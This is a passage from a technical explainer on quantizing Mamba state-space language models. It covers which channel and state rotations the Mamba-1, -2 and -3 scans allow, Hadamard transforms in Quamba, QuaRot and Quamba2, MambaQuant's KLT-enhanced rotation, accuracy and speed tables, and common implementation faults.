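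### The decays in the Mamba-1 scan

The scan is linear in its input once $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ are fixed, so the obstacle is less obvious. Take one of the 16 state slots and let $h_t$ be the vector of that slot's contents across all 5,120 inner channels. Its update is

$$h_t = \Lambda_t h_{t-1} + B_t[n]\,E_t x_t,$$

where $\Lambda_t$ is a diagonal matrix of the decay factors $e^{\Delta_t[c]A[c,n]}$ and $E_t$ is a diagonal matrix of the $\Delta_t[c]$. Suppose the engineer feeds in $Rx_t$ at every token and wants the memory to be $Rh_t$. Multiplying the update by $R$ shows that the old memory should contribute $R\Lambda_t h_{t-1}$. The scan actually computes $\Lambda_t R h_{t-1}$. The two agree for every possible memory only if $R\Lambda_t = \Lambda_t R$. Writing $\lambda_i$ for the decay of channel $i$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of that equation is

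$$R_{ij}\lambda_j = \lambda_i R_{ij}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_{ij}(\lambda_i - \lambda_j) = 0.$$

If two channels decay at different rates, the entry of $R$ that would mix them must be zero. If all the decays are distinct, $R$ is diagonal, and because it must also preserve length, its diagonal entries are all 1 or −1, so the scan allows only sign flips.

The problem appears with two channels that have decays of 0.9 and 0.5, the vector (1, 1), and the same 45-degree rotation as before.

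| | Decay, then rotate | Rotate, then decay |
|---|---|---|
| Decays 0.9 and 0.5 | (1, 1) → (0.9, 0.5) → (0.990, −0.283) | (1, 1) → (1.414, 0) → (1.273, 0) |
| Decays 0.9 and 0.9 | (1, 1) → (0.9, 0.9) → (1.273, 0) | (1, 1) → (1.414, 0) → (1.273, 0) |

With unequal decays, rotating the second result back gives (0.9, 0.9) instead of (0.9, 0.5). The rotation put everything into the first new coordinate, which decays slowly, so the value from channel 2 decays too slowly. The relative error grows with every token. After ten tokens, channel 2 should hold 0.001, but it holds 0.35 in the rotated scan. With equal decays, the order of rotation and decay makes no difference.

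The engineer could make the rotation work by replacing the diagonal decay with $R\Lambda R^\top$, which in the example is a full matrix with 0.7 on the diagonal and −0.2 off it. With 5,120 channels, applying this matrix would take about 26 million multiplications per slot per token instead of 5,120. The matrix would also change at each token, because the decays do.

An engineer can relabel the channels if the parameters are relabelled too. If the diagonal matrix can change to $\Lambda'_t$, the condition becomes $\lambda'_i R_{ij} = R_{ij}\lambda_j$. When the decays are distinct, each row of $R$ then has one nonzero entry, and the decays move with their channels. To relabel the channels in practice, the engineer reorders the rows of $A$, the outputs of the map that produces $\Delta$, and the matching rows and columns of the surrounding weights.

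SiLU then rules out sign flips. The scan input is the output of a SiLU, which never falls below about −0.28, so no change to earlier weights can turn a channel's large positive values into large negative ones. The only changes of basis for the inner channels that carry through a Mamba-1 block without extra computation are reorderings. Reordering doesn't reduce the largest value, so alone it doesn't help a quantizer with one step size, but Quamba2 uses it to put channels of similar size next to each other.

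All of this assumes distinct decays, which is safe for Mamba-1. Even Gu and Dao's simplified pseudocode for the scan, which computes a single number per token, adds a learned offset for each channel before the softplus, so each channel has its own $\Delta$. Many decays will still be close together, because thousands of channels share a narrow range. A rotation within a cluster of similar channels might be accurate enough over a short text, but small differences in decay compound over a longer one. With decays of 0.999 and 0.998 per token, the first channel keeps 50% of its contents after 693 tokens and the second keeps 25%. If a 45-degree rotation had mixed the two, a value of 1 written only to the first channel would by then have leaked 0.125 into the second. The channels would also have to stay similar at every token, since $\Delta$ depends on the text.

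### Rotations within a head in Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

In Mamba-2 the 64 or 128 channels in a head share one decay per token, along with $B$ and $C$. Dao and Gu write the computation for a whole head as $Y = MX$. Each row of $X$ is a token and each column a channel, and $M$ is a token-by-token matrix built from the decays, $B$ and $C$. Rotating the channels multiplies $X$ on the right, and

$$M(XR) = (MX)R$$

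for any matrix $R$ at all, because matrix multiplication is associative. $M$ itself stays the same, because Mamba-2 doesn't compute $B$, $C$ or the decays from $x$. The same formula covers Mamba-1, which in Dao and Gu's account has heads of one channel. The only length-preserving changes to a single number are keeping it and flipping its sign, which is the result the commutation argument gave.

As in Mamba-1, a rotation fails if it mixes channels with different decays, so in Mamba-2 it cannot mix two heads. A rotation can therefore spread an outlier only within its own head. In a head of 64 channels, a single value of 100 can become 64 values of 12.5. Spread over all 5,120 inner channels, it would become values of about 1.4.

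The scan's skip term still breaks the symmetry. It adds $D[c]\,x_t[c]$ to the output, and *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (Shang, Cao and Han, 2026) uses a form of Mamba-2 in which $D$ has a separate entry for each channel. Unless those entries are equal within a head, the engineer has to add the skip term before rotating or after undoing the rotation.

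The steps around the recurrence don't allow the rotation either. In Mamba-2, a convolution and a SiLU come between the input projection and the scan, and the gate comes right after the scan. No existing weight matrix is directly before or after the scan, so the model would have to multiply by $R$ before it and by $R^\top$ after it. For 80 heads of 64 channels, that takes about 655,000 multiplications per token, under 2% of the multiplications in the block's projections.

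*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) incidentally removes one of these barriers by dropping the short convolution and its activation function, so the input projection feeds directly into the scan. The stated reason is model quality. A 440-million-parameter version reached a perplexity of 15.72 without the convolution and 15.85 with it. Channels in a head still share the decay, $\Delta$ and $B$. The new recurrence also writes the previous token's input into memory, but it uses one weight per head, so this step commutes with a rotation too.

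An engineer can build a within-head rotation into Mamba-3's input projection, but undoing it still takes a multiplication at run time because the gate comes next. Sign flips add no computation anywhere in the block, since there is no SiLU to prevent them.

This shortcut applies only to the default version. Mamba-3 also has a variant that feeds four inputs per channel into the memory to use the GPU better. Lahoti and colleagues compute one projection instead of four, then make four copies of it and multiply each copy by its own learned scale for every channel. Those scales are diagonal matrices between the projection and the scan, so a rotation has to come after them.

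Mamba-2 also added an RMSNorm between the gate and the output projection. This norm allows any rotation once its scales move into the output projection. Pure Mamba-3 models omit it. In hybrids with attention layers, Lahoti and colleagues found that a grouped RMSNorm before the gate helped the model retrieve information from texts longer than those it was trained on. A grouped norm divides each group of channels by that group's root mean square, so it allows rotations only within a group.

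### Changing the coordinates of the memory

The same question applies to the state dimension. For one channel, let $h$ be the vector of its 16 state slots. Replacing $h$ with $Mh$, for some invertible matrix $M$, leaves the output unchanged if $B$ becomes $MB$, $C$ becomes $M^{-\top}C$ and the decay matrix $\Lambda$ becomes $M\Lambda M^{-1}$. The block allows this change only if the new decay matrix has a form that the scan can compute.

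In Mamba-1 the decay matrix has to stay diagonal. The 16 slots of a channel start out with 16 different decays, so by the earlier argument $M$ can only reorder or rescale the slots. All channels in the block must use the same $M$ because they share $B$ and $C$. Rescaling adds no computation and leaves the output unchanged. For example, doubling $B[n]$ and halving $C[n]$ doubles the values in slot $n$ but gives the same output.

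In Mamba-2 the decay matrix is a single number times the identity, which commutes with everything, so any invertible $M$ works. Shang and colleagues use this freedom to shrink the state. They find the directions in each head's 128 state slots that the model both writes to and reads from strongly, rotate the slots to line up with those directions, and discard the weakest. If all 128 directions are kept, the rotation leaves the model's output mathematically unchanged. Halving the state raised perplexity on WikiText-2 by an average of 0.3 across models from 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 for a method that deletes the least important original slots.

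Their measurements also show that the useful directions differ from the slots. In the 130-million-parameter model, the best 32 directions kept 96.6% of the combined write and read strength, compared with 70.0% for the best 32 slots.

Even here, the rotation adds computation at each token. Mamba-2 computes $B$ and $C$ through a convolution and a SiLU, so Shang and colleagues can't build the rotation into the projection weights and instead multiply $B$ and $C$ by a small matrix. The rotation would also do little for the outliers that the Quamba2 paper reports in these tensors. Those outliers were whole groups of 128 numbers that were larger than other groups, and a change of slot coordinates only mixes numbers within a group.

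Mamba-3 groups the slots in pairs. At each token, it shrinks all pairs by one shared factor and rotates each pair by its own angle, which depends on the text. Lahoti and colleagues introduced the rotation so that the model could keep track of alternating states. For example, to tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, a pair can rotate by 180 degrees at each 1 and stay still at each 0. Positive decays can't do this because they can only shrink a number. After adjusting for guessing, Mamba-2 scored 0.90% on this task and Mamba-3 scored 100%.

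Rotation restricts the allowed changes of basis. Each pair acts like one complex number multiplied by another, so the condition $M_{ij}(\lambda_i - \lambda_j) = 0$ still applies, now with complex decays. Pairs that rotate by different angles therefore can't mix. A fixed extra rotation within a pair is allowed, because rotations of a plane commute.

### When a recurrence has a diagonal form

The three Mamba designs look quite different, but Rochau (2026) gives a criterion that covers them all in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*. A single fixed change of state coordinates can make a model's decay matrices diagonal for every input and token exactly when each matrix is diagonalizable and every pair of them commutes. This is a classical result from linear algebra, which Rochau applies to the whole set of matrices that a model can produce.

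Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 have a fixed real basis in which every state update is diagonal. Mamba-3 has one only over the complex numbers, because rotating a plane by any angle other than 0 or 180 degrees leaves no real direction unchanged. DeltaNet, another recurrent design, generally has no such basis. Before writing to its memory, it erases some or all of what the memory holds along a chosen direction. For example, erasing (1, 1) fully along the horizontal axis and then along the diagonal gives (−0.5, 0.5), while the opposite order gives (0, 0). Diagonal updates give the same result in either order, so no fixed basis can make both erasures diagonal.

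Whether a diagonal state matrix picks out particular axes depends on its entries. If they are distinct, as in Mamba-1, the matrix is diagonal in only one set of axes, apart from their order and scale. If they are all equal, as in Mamba-2, the matrix is the same in every set of axes, so the recurrence doesn't single any out.

Rochau's criterion is restrictive mainly because it requires fixed coordinates. If the coordinates may change from token to token, any recurrence with invertible decay matrices can be made diagonal, with no decay at all. For example, with decays of 0.9 and 0.5, dividing the two memories at token $t$ by $0.9^t$ and $0.5^t$ removes the decay. The model then has to multiply what it writes to the second memory by $2^t$, which passes a billion at token 30. Rochau notes that Mamba-2's fast algorithm uses this kind of rescaling inside each chunk of text and restarts it with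 each chunk to avoid overflow. That would explain the exponential growth with position that *SSDi8* measured in the scaled scan input.

Mamba-3's code also uses moving coordinates. It applies the accumulated rotation to $B$ and $C$ instead of rotating the pairs, which leaves one real decay per head, as in Mamba-2. Any further fixed change of slot coordinates then commutes with the recurrence, provided that it comes after the accumulated rotation. The changes allowed for Mamba-3's slots therefore depend on whether one analyses the recurrence as the paper defines it or as the GPU computes it.

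By Rochau's criterion, letting the text control the turning angles does not change the basis, because all rotations of the same pairs share one set of complex axes. The text changes only how fast each pair turns. Soydan and colleagues object to text-dependent angles because they think the model would redefine its basis of modes at every step. Their objection may still hold in practice, since such angles made their own model for irregular time series less accurate.

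### The allowed changes, operation by operation

In the table, relabelling means reordering the channels or slots together with their parameters.

| Operation | Changes of basis it allows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear projection | any rotation, on either side | the weight matrix absorbs it |
| Residual addition | any rotation, the same one in every block | both terms need the same coordinates |
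| RMSNorm | any rotation, once the learned scales are in the next weight | rotations preserve length |
| Grouped RMSNorm (some Mamba-3 hybrids) | rotations within a group | each group has its own root mean square |
| Depthwise convolution | relabelling, sign flips | each channel has its own four weights |
| SiLU | relabelling | it bends each coordinate separately and treats positive and negative values differently |
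| Gate | relabelling of $y$ and $z$ together; sign flips and rescaling of $y$ | it multiplies each channel by its own number, which changes with the token |
| Mamba-1 scan, channels | relabelling, sign flips | each channel has its own decays |
| Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 scan, channels | any rotation within a head | the channels in a head share the decay, $B$ and $C$ |
| Skip term $D$ | relabelling, sign flips | each channel can have its own weight |
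| Mamba-1 state slots | relabelling, rescaling | each slot has its own decay |
| Mamba-2 state slots | any invertible matrix | one decay serves all slots in a head |
| Mamba-3 state slots, as defined | relabelling of pairs, a fixed turn and rescaling within each pair | each pair turns by its own angle |
| Mamba-3 state slots, as computed | any invertible matrix | the turns are in $B$ and $C$, which leaves one decay per head |

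## Rotating the scan's output with a Hadamard transform

The scan output holds the largest values in a Mamba block. A rotation applied to it can't be undone after the gate that follows, so an engineer can instead rotate the gated vector just before the output projection, round it in the new coordinates, and build the inverse rotation into the projection's weights. Quamba does this with the Hadamard transform, which spreads a single large value evenly over all channels and takes little compute.

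### How the transform works

A Hadamard matrix $H_n$ is an $n \times n$ table of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to one another. Each row has length $\sqrt{n}$, so $H_n H_n^\top = nI$, and dividing the matrix by $\sqrt{n}$ turns it into a rotation. The Walsh-Hadamard matrices have sizes that are powers of two. Each consists of four copies of the next smaller one, with one copy negated:

$$H_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H_{2k} = \begin{bmatrix} H_k & H_k \\ H_k & -H_k \end{bmatrix}.$$

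Because of this repetition, a computer can apply the transform by replacing pairs $(a, b)$ with $(a+b, a-b)$, without using all $n^2$ entries. It does this first for neighbours, then for numbers two places apart, then four, and so on. For (100, 2, 1, 3), the first pass gives (102, 98, 4, −2) and the second gives (106, 96, 98, 100). Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives (53, 48, 49, 50), which has the same length as the original vector and about half its maximum. The algorithm makes $\log_2 n$ passes of $n$ additions or subtractions each, so 1,024 channels take 10,240 operations instead of about a million.

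Mamba-2.8B has 5,120 inner channels, which is not a power of two, so the usual solution is to factor the size into a power of two and the size of another known Hadamard matrix. Above size 2, Hadamard matrices exist only at multiples of 4, so 1,024 × 5 fails, but 256 × 20 works. The transform then takes about 5,120 × (8 + 20), or 143,000, operations per token, which is 0.4% of the number of multiplications in the block's projections.

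### The 1,024-channel vector after rotation

Suppose one channel of a vector is 100 and the other 1,023 are 1. Every entry of the normalized Hadamard matrix is 1/32 or −1/32, so the 100 contributes either 3.125 or −3.125 to each of the 1,024 new coordinates.

The ordinary channels can still add up to a smaller outlier after the rotation. The first row of a Walsh-Hadamard matrix is all 1s, so the first new coordinate is (100 + 1,023)/32 = 35.1, while every other coordinate has size 3.1. The 8-bit step size therefore falls only from 0.79 to 0.28.

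Flipping the signs of randomly chosen channels before the rotation fixes this. The ordinary values then mostly cancel, adding to each coordinate a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The largest coordinate is typically around 6.4, which gives a step of 0.05, about sixteen times finer than without the rotation. The length of the error vector falls from 6.8 to about 0.5, and undoing the rotation doesn't change that length.

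At 4 bits the step is 0.91 and the error has length 8.4, about a quarter of the ordinary channels' combined length of 32. The copy is coarse, but without the rotation, 4-bit rounding erased those channels.

Quamba uses the plain Hadamard matrix, without random signs. The scan output can be positive or negative, so its ordinary channels should cancel better than those in this example.

A random rotation also spreads out the 100, but less evenly. Its entries vary around a typical size of 1/32, and the largest of 1,024 entries is more than three times that, so the largest output value would be about 10. *DFRot* (2024) compares the two kinds of rotation in Llama transformers. Both helped at 8 bits, but Hadamard matrices with random signs were clearly better at 4 bits. The gap disappeared when the tokens with massive activations were kept in 16 bits. This fits the arithmetic, because the activation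 vector of such a token is close to a vector with one large entry.

### QuaRot, the transformer version

Quamba adapted the Hadamard rotation from work on transformers. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotated the residual stream of Llama-2 models with one randomized Hadamard matrix and merged it into the weights on either side. Inside the blocks, they added transforms that run at inference. With weights, activations and the attention cache in 4 bits, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.47 to 6.10 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 3.32 to 3.79 for the 70-billion-parameter model. With SmoothQuant, the smaller model's perplexity was 83.12.

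Two parts of QuaRot have close counterparts in Mamba. Within an attention head, the same weights mix the tokens of every channel, so a rotation of the head's channels passes through attention and the next weight matrix cancels it. The Mamba-2 scan has the same symmetry. Llama's feed-forward layers multiply two vectors entry by entry before their last projection, as Mamba's gate does. No weight matrix can absorb a rotation there, so QuaRot computes one at run time, just before the projection. Quamba applies its output transform at the equivalent point.

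### Quamba's recipe for the scan output

The method relies on one identity. If $W$ is the output projection and $y$ the vector that enters it, then

$$W y = W\left(\tfrac{1}{n} H_n^\top H_n\right) y = \tfrac{1}{n}\,(W H_n^\top)(H_n y).$$

The engineer prepares the model once:

1. Run the calibration sentences through the unquantized model, compute $H_n y$ at every token, and record the largest absolute value.
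2. Divide that value by 127 to get the step size $s_y$.
3. Replace $W$ with $W H_n^\top$, then round the new weights to 8 bits.

For each token, the quantized model then does the following:

1. It runs the scan, which returns $y$ in 16 bits, and applies the gate.
2. It computes $H_n y$ with the fast algorithm and divides by $s_y$ in the same pass.
3. It rounds the result to 8-bit integers and multiplies by the stored weights. The factor $1/n$ is a single constant, so it can go into the final rescaling.

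Chiang and colleagues leave the gate out of their formulas for simplicity, so the published equation transforms the scan output directly. A running model has to apply the gate before the transform. In Mamba-2, which normalizes the gated vector, the transform comes after the normalization.

### Which rotations the engineer can merge beforehand

The weight matrices on either side of the residual stream can absorb a rotation of it. The vector that enters the output projection has a weight matrix only after it, so the forward Hadamard transform must run at every token. The inverse can be merged into the output projection's weights, so it adds no computation.

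Quamba2 uses both kinds of rotation. Writing $R_{5120}$ and $R_{2560}$ for normalized Hadamard matrices of the inner and outer widths of Mamba-2.8B, it replaces the weights as follows:

$$W_{\text{out}} \to R_{2560}\, W_{\text{out}}\, R_{5120}^\top, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}\, R_{2560}^\top.$$

The factor on the right of $W_{\text{out}}$ undoes the run-time transform. The factor on its left rotates what the block adds to the residual stream, and the next block's input projection undoes that rotation. The embedding table and the final output layer need the same rotation. Chiang and colleagues merge the matrices before rounding the weights.

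Rotating the residual stream made little difference at 8 bits. Over six tasks and five runs, Mamba-2.8B averaged 62.0% with Quamba and 62.2% with Quamba2, which adds this rotation and also rounds the scan input differently.

### Accuracy and speed

Quamba also clips the rarest large values of the scan input. For Mamba-2.8B, Chiang and colleagues compared the combined method with SmoothQuant and with a full port of QuaRot. They measured accuracy on six tasks and time per generated token on two Nvidia chips: the A5000, a workstation GPU, and the Orin Nano, a small device with 8 GB of memory. All the quantized models are W8A8.

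| Method | Six-task average | LAMBADA | WikiText-2 perplexity | Orin Nano | A5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 63.1% | 69.1% | 9.45 | 103.56 ms | 9.86 ms |
| Static rounding | 45.9% | 20.0% | 78.63 | not reported | not reported |
| SmoothQuant | 57.3% | 46.6% | 13.59 | 56.53 ms | 6.81 ms |
| Full QuaRot port | 62.4% | 65.9% | 9.89 | 67.76 ms | 10.46 ms |
| Quamba | 62.2% | 65.9% | 9.91 | 60.17 ms | 8.12 ms |

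Quamba's average accuracy is 0.9 points lower than the 16-bit model's, and it generates text 1.72 times faster on the Orin Nano and 1.21 times faster on the A5000. LAMBADA accuracy falls by 3.2 points, while the score on the harder ARC science questions rises by 0.7, which is probably noise. The Quamba2 paper reran Quamba on the 1.4b and 2.8b models and got averages 0.5 and 0.2 points below the original ones, so the accuracy gap between Quamba and the QuaRot port means little.

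The port also rotates the scan input. Neither the convolution before it nor the scan after it can absorb the matrix, so each block must apply the transform, round, and apply the inverse before the scan starts. The block must also rearrange the data in memory twice, because the convolution and the scan store the channels on a different axis from the one the transform works on. On the A5000, the port is slower than the 16-bit model it was meant to speed up.

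SmoothQuant adds no work at run time, so comparing it with Quamba gives a rough estimate of how long the output transform takes: 3.6 ms per token on the Orin Nano (6% of Quamba's total) and 1.3 ms on the A5000 (16%). These shares are far larger than expected from the operation count. A faster kernel (the GPU routine that computes the transform) would reduce them. Agarwal, Astra and colleagues (2024), of IBM and Meta, report one that is typically 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast on an Nvidia A100 as the kernel Quamba adapts.

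There is less evidence on larger models. For Jamba, Chiang and colleagues report only LAMBADA accuracy. They used Quamba on the Mamba blocks, where LLM.int8 had failed, and kept LLM.int8 on the other layers. Accuracy was 72.9%, one point lower than with the Mamba blocks in 16 bits.

### Separating the transform from the clipping

The Quamba paper also tests the two techniques separately. The scores are averages over the six tasks.

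| Model | Plain W8A8 | Clipping only | Transform only | Both | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 37.4% | 38.7% | 41.8% | 43.5% | 44.7% |
| 370M | 40.6% | 41.9% | 47.8% | 49.0% | 51.6% |
| 1.4B | 42.1% | 47.4% | 50.8% | 58.4% | 59.7% |
| 2.8B | 45.9% | 48.5% | 56.4% | 62.2% | 63.0% |

The transform gains more than clipping at every model size, and its gain grows with the model, from 4.4 points to 10.5. Clipping alone gains between 1.3 and 5.3 points. In the 2.8B model, the transform alone closes 61% of the gap to 16-bit precision, clipping alone closes 15%, and the two together close 95%.

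In the two smaller models, the separate gains add up almost exactly to the combined gain. In the larger models, the combined gain exceeds the sum, at 16.3 points against 13.1 for 2.8B and 16.3 against 14.0 for 1.4B. One possible reason is that either source of error alone can spoil many answers, so fixing one helps fully only when the other is fixed too. The headline 0.9-point loss therefore depends on both techniques, not on the Hadamard transform alone.

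Chiang and colleagues add the parts of Quamba2 one at a time to Mamba2-8B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8), and measure accuracy on LAMBADA. The 16-bit model scores 71.2%. The W4A8 model failed without the transform and reached 53.8% with it. A better method for rounding the weights raised accuracy to 55.1%, and finer step sizes for $B$, $C$ and the scan input raised it to 68.8%. With 4-bit activations as well as 4-bit weights, Mamba-2.8B collapsed under both Quamba and the QuaRot port.

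The transform also helps when the activations stay in 16 bits and only the weights go down to 4. In Mamba2-8B it raised LAMBADA accuracy from 64.7% to 69.6%. Chiang and colleagues explain that large activations amplify the rounding errors in the output projection's weights, but this explanation looks incomplete. If the weight errors are independent and of typical size $\varepsilon$, they add an error of about $\varepsilon \lVert y \rVert$ to each output, and a rotation doesn't change $\lVert y \rVert$. In the 1,024-channel example, the error is $105\,\varepsilon$ with or without the transform. Under that assumption, the gain has to come from a smaller $\varepsilon$, which is plausible because merging the Hadamard matrix into the weights also spreads out extreme weights and so allows a finer step size.

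### How a faulty implementation shows

With rounding switched off, the rotated model should reproduce the original model's outputs, apart from tiny floating-point differences. Several common faults fail this test:

- Wrong axis. The kernel that Quamba adapts transforms the last axis of its input, according to PyPI's *Fast Hadamard Transform in CUDA, with a PyTorch interface* (PyPI is the public index of Python packages). Mamba-1's scan keeps tokens on that axis. Without a transpose, the transform mixes tokens instead of channels, and later tokens leak into earlier ones. It also makes the outliers worse: a channel that stays at 100 for 1,024 tokens turns into a single value of 3,200. When the model generates one token at a time, the axis has length 1 and the transform does nothing, so the symptoms differ between reading a prompt and writing a reply.
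- Missing $1/n$. The block's output is then 5,120 times too large in Mamba-2.8B. If only one of the two matrices is normalized, it is about 72 times too large. This is an easy mistake, because the Quamba paper's background section gives the inverse without the factor and its recipe includes it. Packages differ too. The kernel's output is unnormalized by default, while PyPI's *Fast Walsh–Hadamard Transform (FWHT) in PyTorch* normalizes, so applying that version twice returns the input.
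- Sizes that are not powers of two. The kernel silently pads its input with zeros, from 5,120 channels to 8,192. The output no longer fits the projection, and code that keeps only the first 5,120 coordinates discards part of the vector. The fault doesn't appear in Mamba2-8B, whose inner width is already 8,192.
- Transform before the gate. No later weight can repair the result.

A wrong step size passes the test because the step size matters only when rounding is on. If the engineer calibrates on the unrotated vector in the 1,024-channel example, the step stays at 0.79. The rotated values reach only about 6.4, so they use eight of the 127 positive levels and most of the gain disappears. With an unnormalized transform, the same values reach about 205, and the quantizer clips everything above 100. In either case, the model is correct in 16 bits but loses much more accuracy at 8 bits than in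 the published results.

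## Evening out the channel variances that a Hadamard transform leaves unequal

A Hadamard transform spreads one large value evenly over the new channels at a single token. But when all channels share one rounding step size, the channel with the widest range over many tokens sets it, so the channels also need similar ranges. Xu and colleagues found that plain Hadamard transforms left the ranges of Mamba's channels uneven. When they applied QuaRot to a fine-tuned Vim-T, the smallest of the Vim image models, with 8-bit weights and activations, its ImageNet classification accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.4%.

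MambaQuant adds a correction before each Hadamard transform. If the transform can be merged into the weights beforehand, the correction is a rotation onto the data's principal components. If the transform has to run at every token, the correction divides each channel by its own factor.

### How correlation makes the variances unequal

Let $X$ be a table with one row per token and one column per channel, with each column's average subtracted. Its covariance matrix $C$ holds the variance of channel $i$ in entry $C_{ii}$ and the covariance of channels $i$ and $j$ in entry $C_{ij}$. The covariance is positive if the two channels tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The entries of a normalized Hadamard matrix for $m$ channels are $s_{i\ell}/\sqrt{m}$, where each $s_{i\ell}$ is 1 or −1. New channel $\ell$ is therefore a signed sum of all the old ones, with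 variance

$$V_\ell = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i C_{ii} \;+\; \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i<j} s_{i\ell}\,s_{j\ell}\,C_{ij}.$$

The first term is the average of the old variances, which is the same for every new channel. The second term adds up the covariances with signs that differ from one new channel to the next. The second terms sum to zero over all $m$ new channels, because a rotation doesn't change the total variance. For the same reason, no rotation can push the largest variance below the average.

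If the channels are uncorrelated, the second term is zero and every new channel's variance is exactly the average of the old variances. For example, if one of 1,024 uncorrelated channels has a variance of 10,000 and the others each have a variance of 1, a Hadamard transform gives every new channel a variance of about 10.8.

Xu and colleagues write the same variance in terms of the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and use that form to argue that no fixed matrix can equalize the variances for every dataset. Their argument is correct, but it doesn't show which datasets have this problem. The signed sum shows that a Hadamard transform leaves the variances unequal only when channels are correlated.

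In the two-channel drawing, rotating an outlier channel's cloud by 45 degrees puts it on the diagonal and makes the two variances equal. The same rotation moves a cloud that starts on the diagonal onto an axis. For example, two channels with a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 0.9 become channels with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Neither channel was an outlier before the rotation, and nothing about them suggests that the model treats its axes specially. So if a Hadamard transform fails to even out the variances, that is evidence that the channels are correlated, but not, by itself, evidence of a privileged basis.

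Randomly flipping the signs of the old channels before the transform makes very unequal new variances less likely. If the old channels have similar variances and a typical correlation of $\rho$, the new variances typically deviate from the average by a fraction of about $\sqrt{2}\,\rho$. A typical correlation of 0.1 gives a deviation of 14% in variance, or about 7% in range, which hardly affects the step size. After random flips, only strong correlations among many channels leave the variances very unequal.

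The formula above assumes that the channels average to zero. A channel that stays at 100 has no variance but still forces a coarse step. For such channels, the average square matters instead of the variance, and the formula gives it if $C_{ij}$ is the average product of channels $i$ and $j$. Channels with steady positive averages then behave like correlated ones, which is why the first new coordinate in the earlier 1,024-channel example reached 35.1 without random signs. Xu and colleagues report that the channel averages of Mamba's weights and activations are typically close to zero.

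### The paper's four-channel example

To illustrate the problem, Xu and colleagues take a small table $R$ of four rows and four channels and multiply it by $H$, the Walsh-Hadamard matrix for four channels divided by 2. The table $R$ is:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| Row 4 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 6 |

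Each column of $R$ sums to zero, so its variance is the sum of its squared entries divided by 3. The table below gives the variances of $R$ and of four rotated versions.

| Channels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 6.67 | 8.67 | 20.67 |
| After Hadamard | 1.83 | 30.5 | 7.5 | 2.17 |
| After flipping the sign of channel 4, then Hadamard | 11.17 | 6.5 | 12.17 | 12.17 |
| After rotation onto principal components | 33.15 | 7.57 | 1.27 | 0 |
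| After rotation onto principal components, then Hadamard | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The paper prints the third channel's variance after the Hadamard transform as 8.75, but multiplying out $RH$ gives 7.5. The printed value must be a slip, because it would make the four variances add up to 43.25, while the original ones add up to 42.

Here the transform raised the largest variance from 20.67 to 30.5. The second column of $H$ has the signs +, −, +, −. In $R$, channels 1 and 3 have a positive covariance, as do channels 2 and 4, and every other pair has a negative covariance. With these signs, all six covariances increase the variance of the second transformed channel, adding 20 to the average variance of 10.5.

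Flipping the sign of one channel breaks this match. Of the 16 ways to choose signs for four channels, the eight with an odd number of flips give the much more even variances in the third row, in some order, and the other eight give the paper's uneven ones. The paper's analysis uses a fixed Hadamard matrix without random signs, so its example makes the transform look worse than a randomized version would on average.

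### Rotating onto the principal components first

The Karhunen-Loève transform (KLT) removes the correlations. It rotates the data onto its principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. MambaQuant's KLT-enhanced rotation works as follows:

1. Run calibration data through the model, collect the table $X$ at the chosen site, and subtract each channel's average.
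2. Compute the covariance matrix and its eigenvectors. The eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix $K$, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ are the variances along them.
3. Multiply by a Hadamard matrix to get $H_K = KH$.
4. Rotate the data with $H_K$ and merge its inverse, $H_K^\top$, into the weights that follow.

After the rotation by $K$, all covariances are zero, so the Hadamard transform gives every channel the same variance, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \lambda_j$. Both steps are necessary. Rotating onto the principal components alone concentrates the variance as much as any rotation can, and leaves one channel with a variance of 33.15 in the four-channel example.

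If the channels are uncorrelated, $K$ can be the identity, which makes the KLT-enhanced rotation an ordinary Hadamard transform. Any gain from the KLT therefore depends on correlation between the channels.

Xu and colleagues plot how rotation affects the activations that enter the gate projection when they are rounded to 4 bits with one step size. The average rounding error is 0.0051 for the original activations, 0.0033 after a Hadamard transform and 0.0016 after the KLT-enhanced rotation.

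$K$ is a full matrix with no repeating pattern, so there is no fast algorithm for multiplying by it. Where a vector has weight matrices on both sides, $K$ can be merged into them in advance, which adds no computation at run time. MambaQuant does this on the residual stream and on the narrow vector passed between the two maps that produce $\Delta$. On the 5,120 gated channers before the output projection, multiplying by a full matrix would take 26 million multiplications per token, two thirds as many as all of the block's large projections combined. For its run-time rotations, MambaQuant therefore uses smoothing followed by a Hadamard transform, which takes much less computation.

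| Site | Correction | Rotation | Work at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | KLT | Hadamard | none, merged into weights |
| Narrow vector between the two maps to $\Delta$ | KLT | Hadamard | none, merged into weights |
| Gated vector before the output projection | smoothing over 5,120 channels | Hadamard | smoothing factor and transform |
| Memory $h$ before its multiplication by $C_t$ | smoothing over 16 state slots | Hadamard | transform |

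In practice the variances are only approximately equal, because $K$ is exact for only one covariance matrix. All blocks share the coordinates of the residual stream, so they must use the same $K$, even though each block adds its own output to the stream and can change its covariance. The rotation also changes the weights that read the stream, whose columns have a different covariance from the activations. $K$ is computed from calibration data, so it may fit other inputs less well, but Xu and colleagues report that the KLT-enhanced rotation was no worse than a plain Hadamard transform on images unlike the calibration set.

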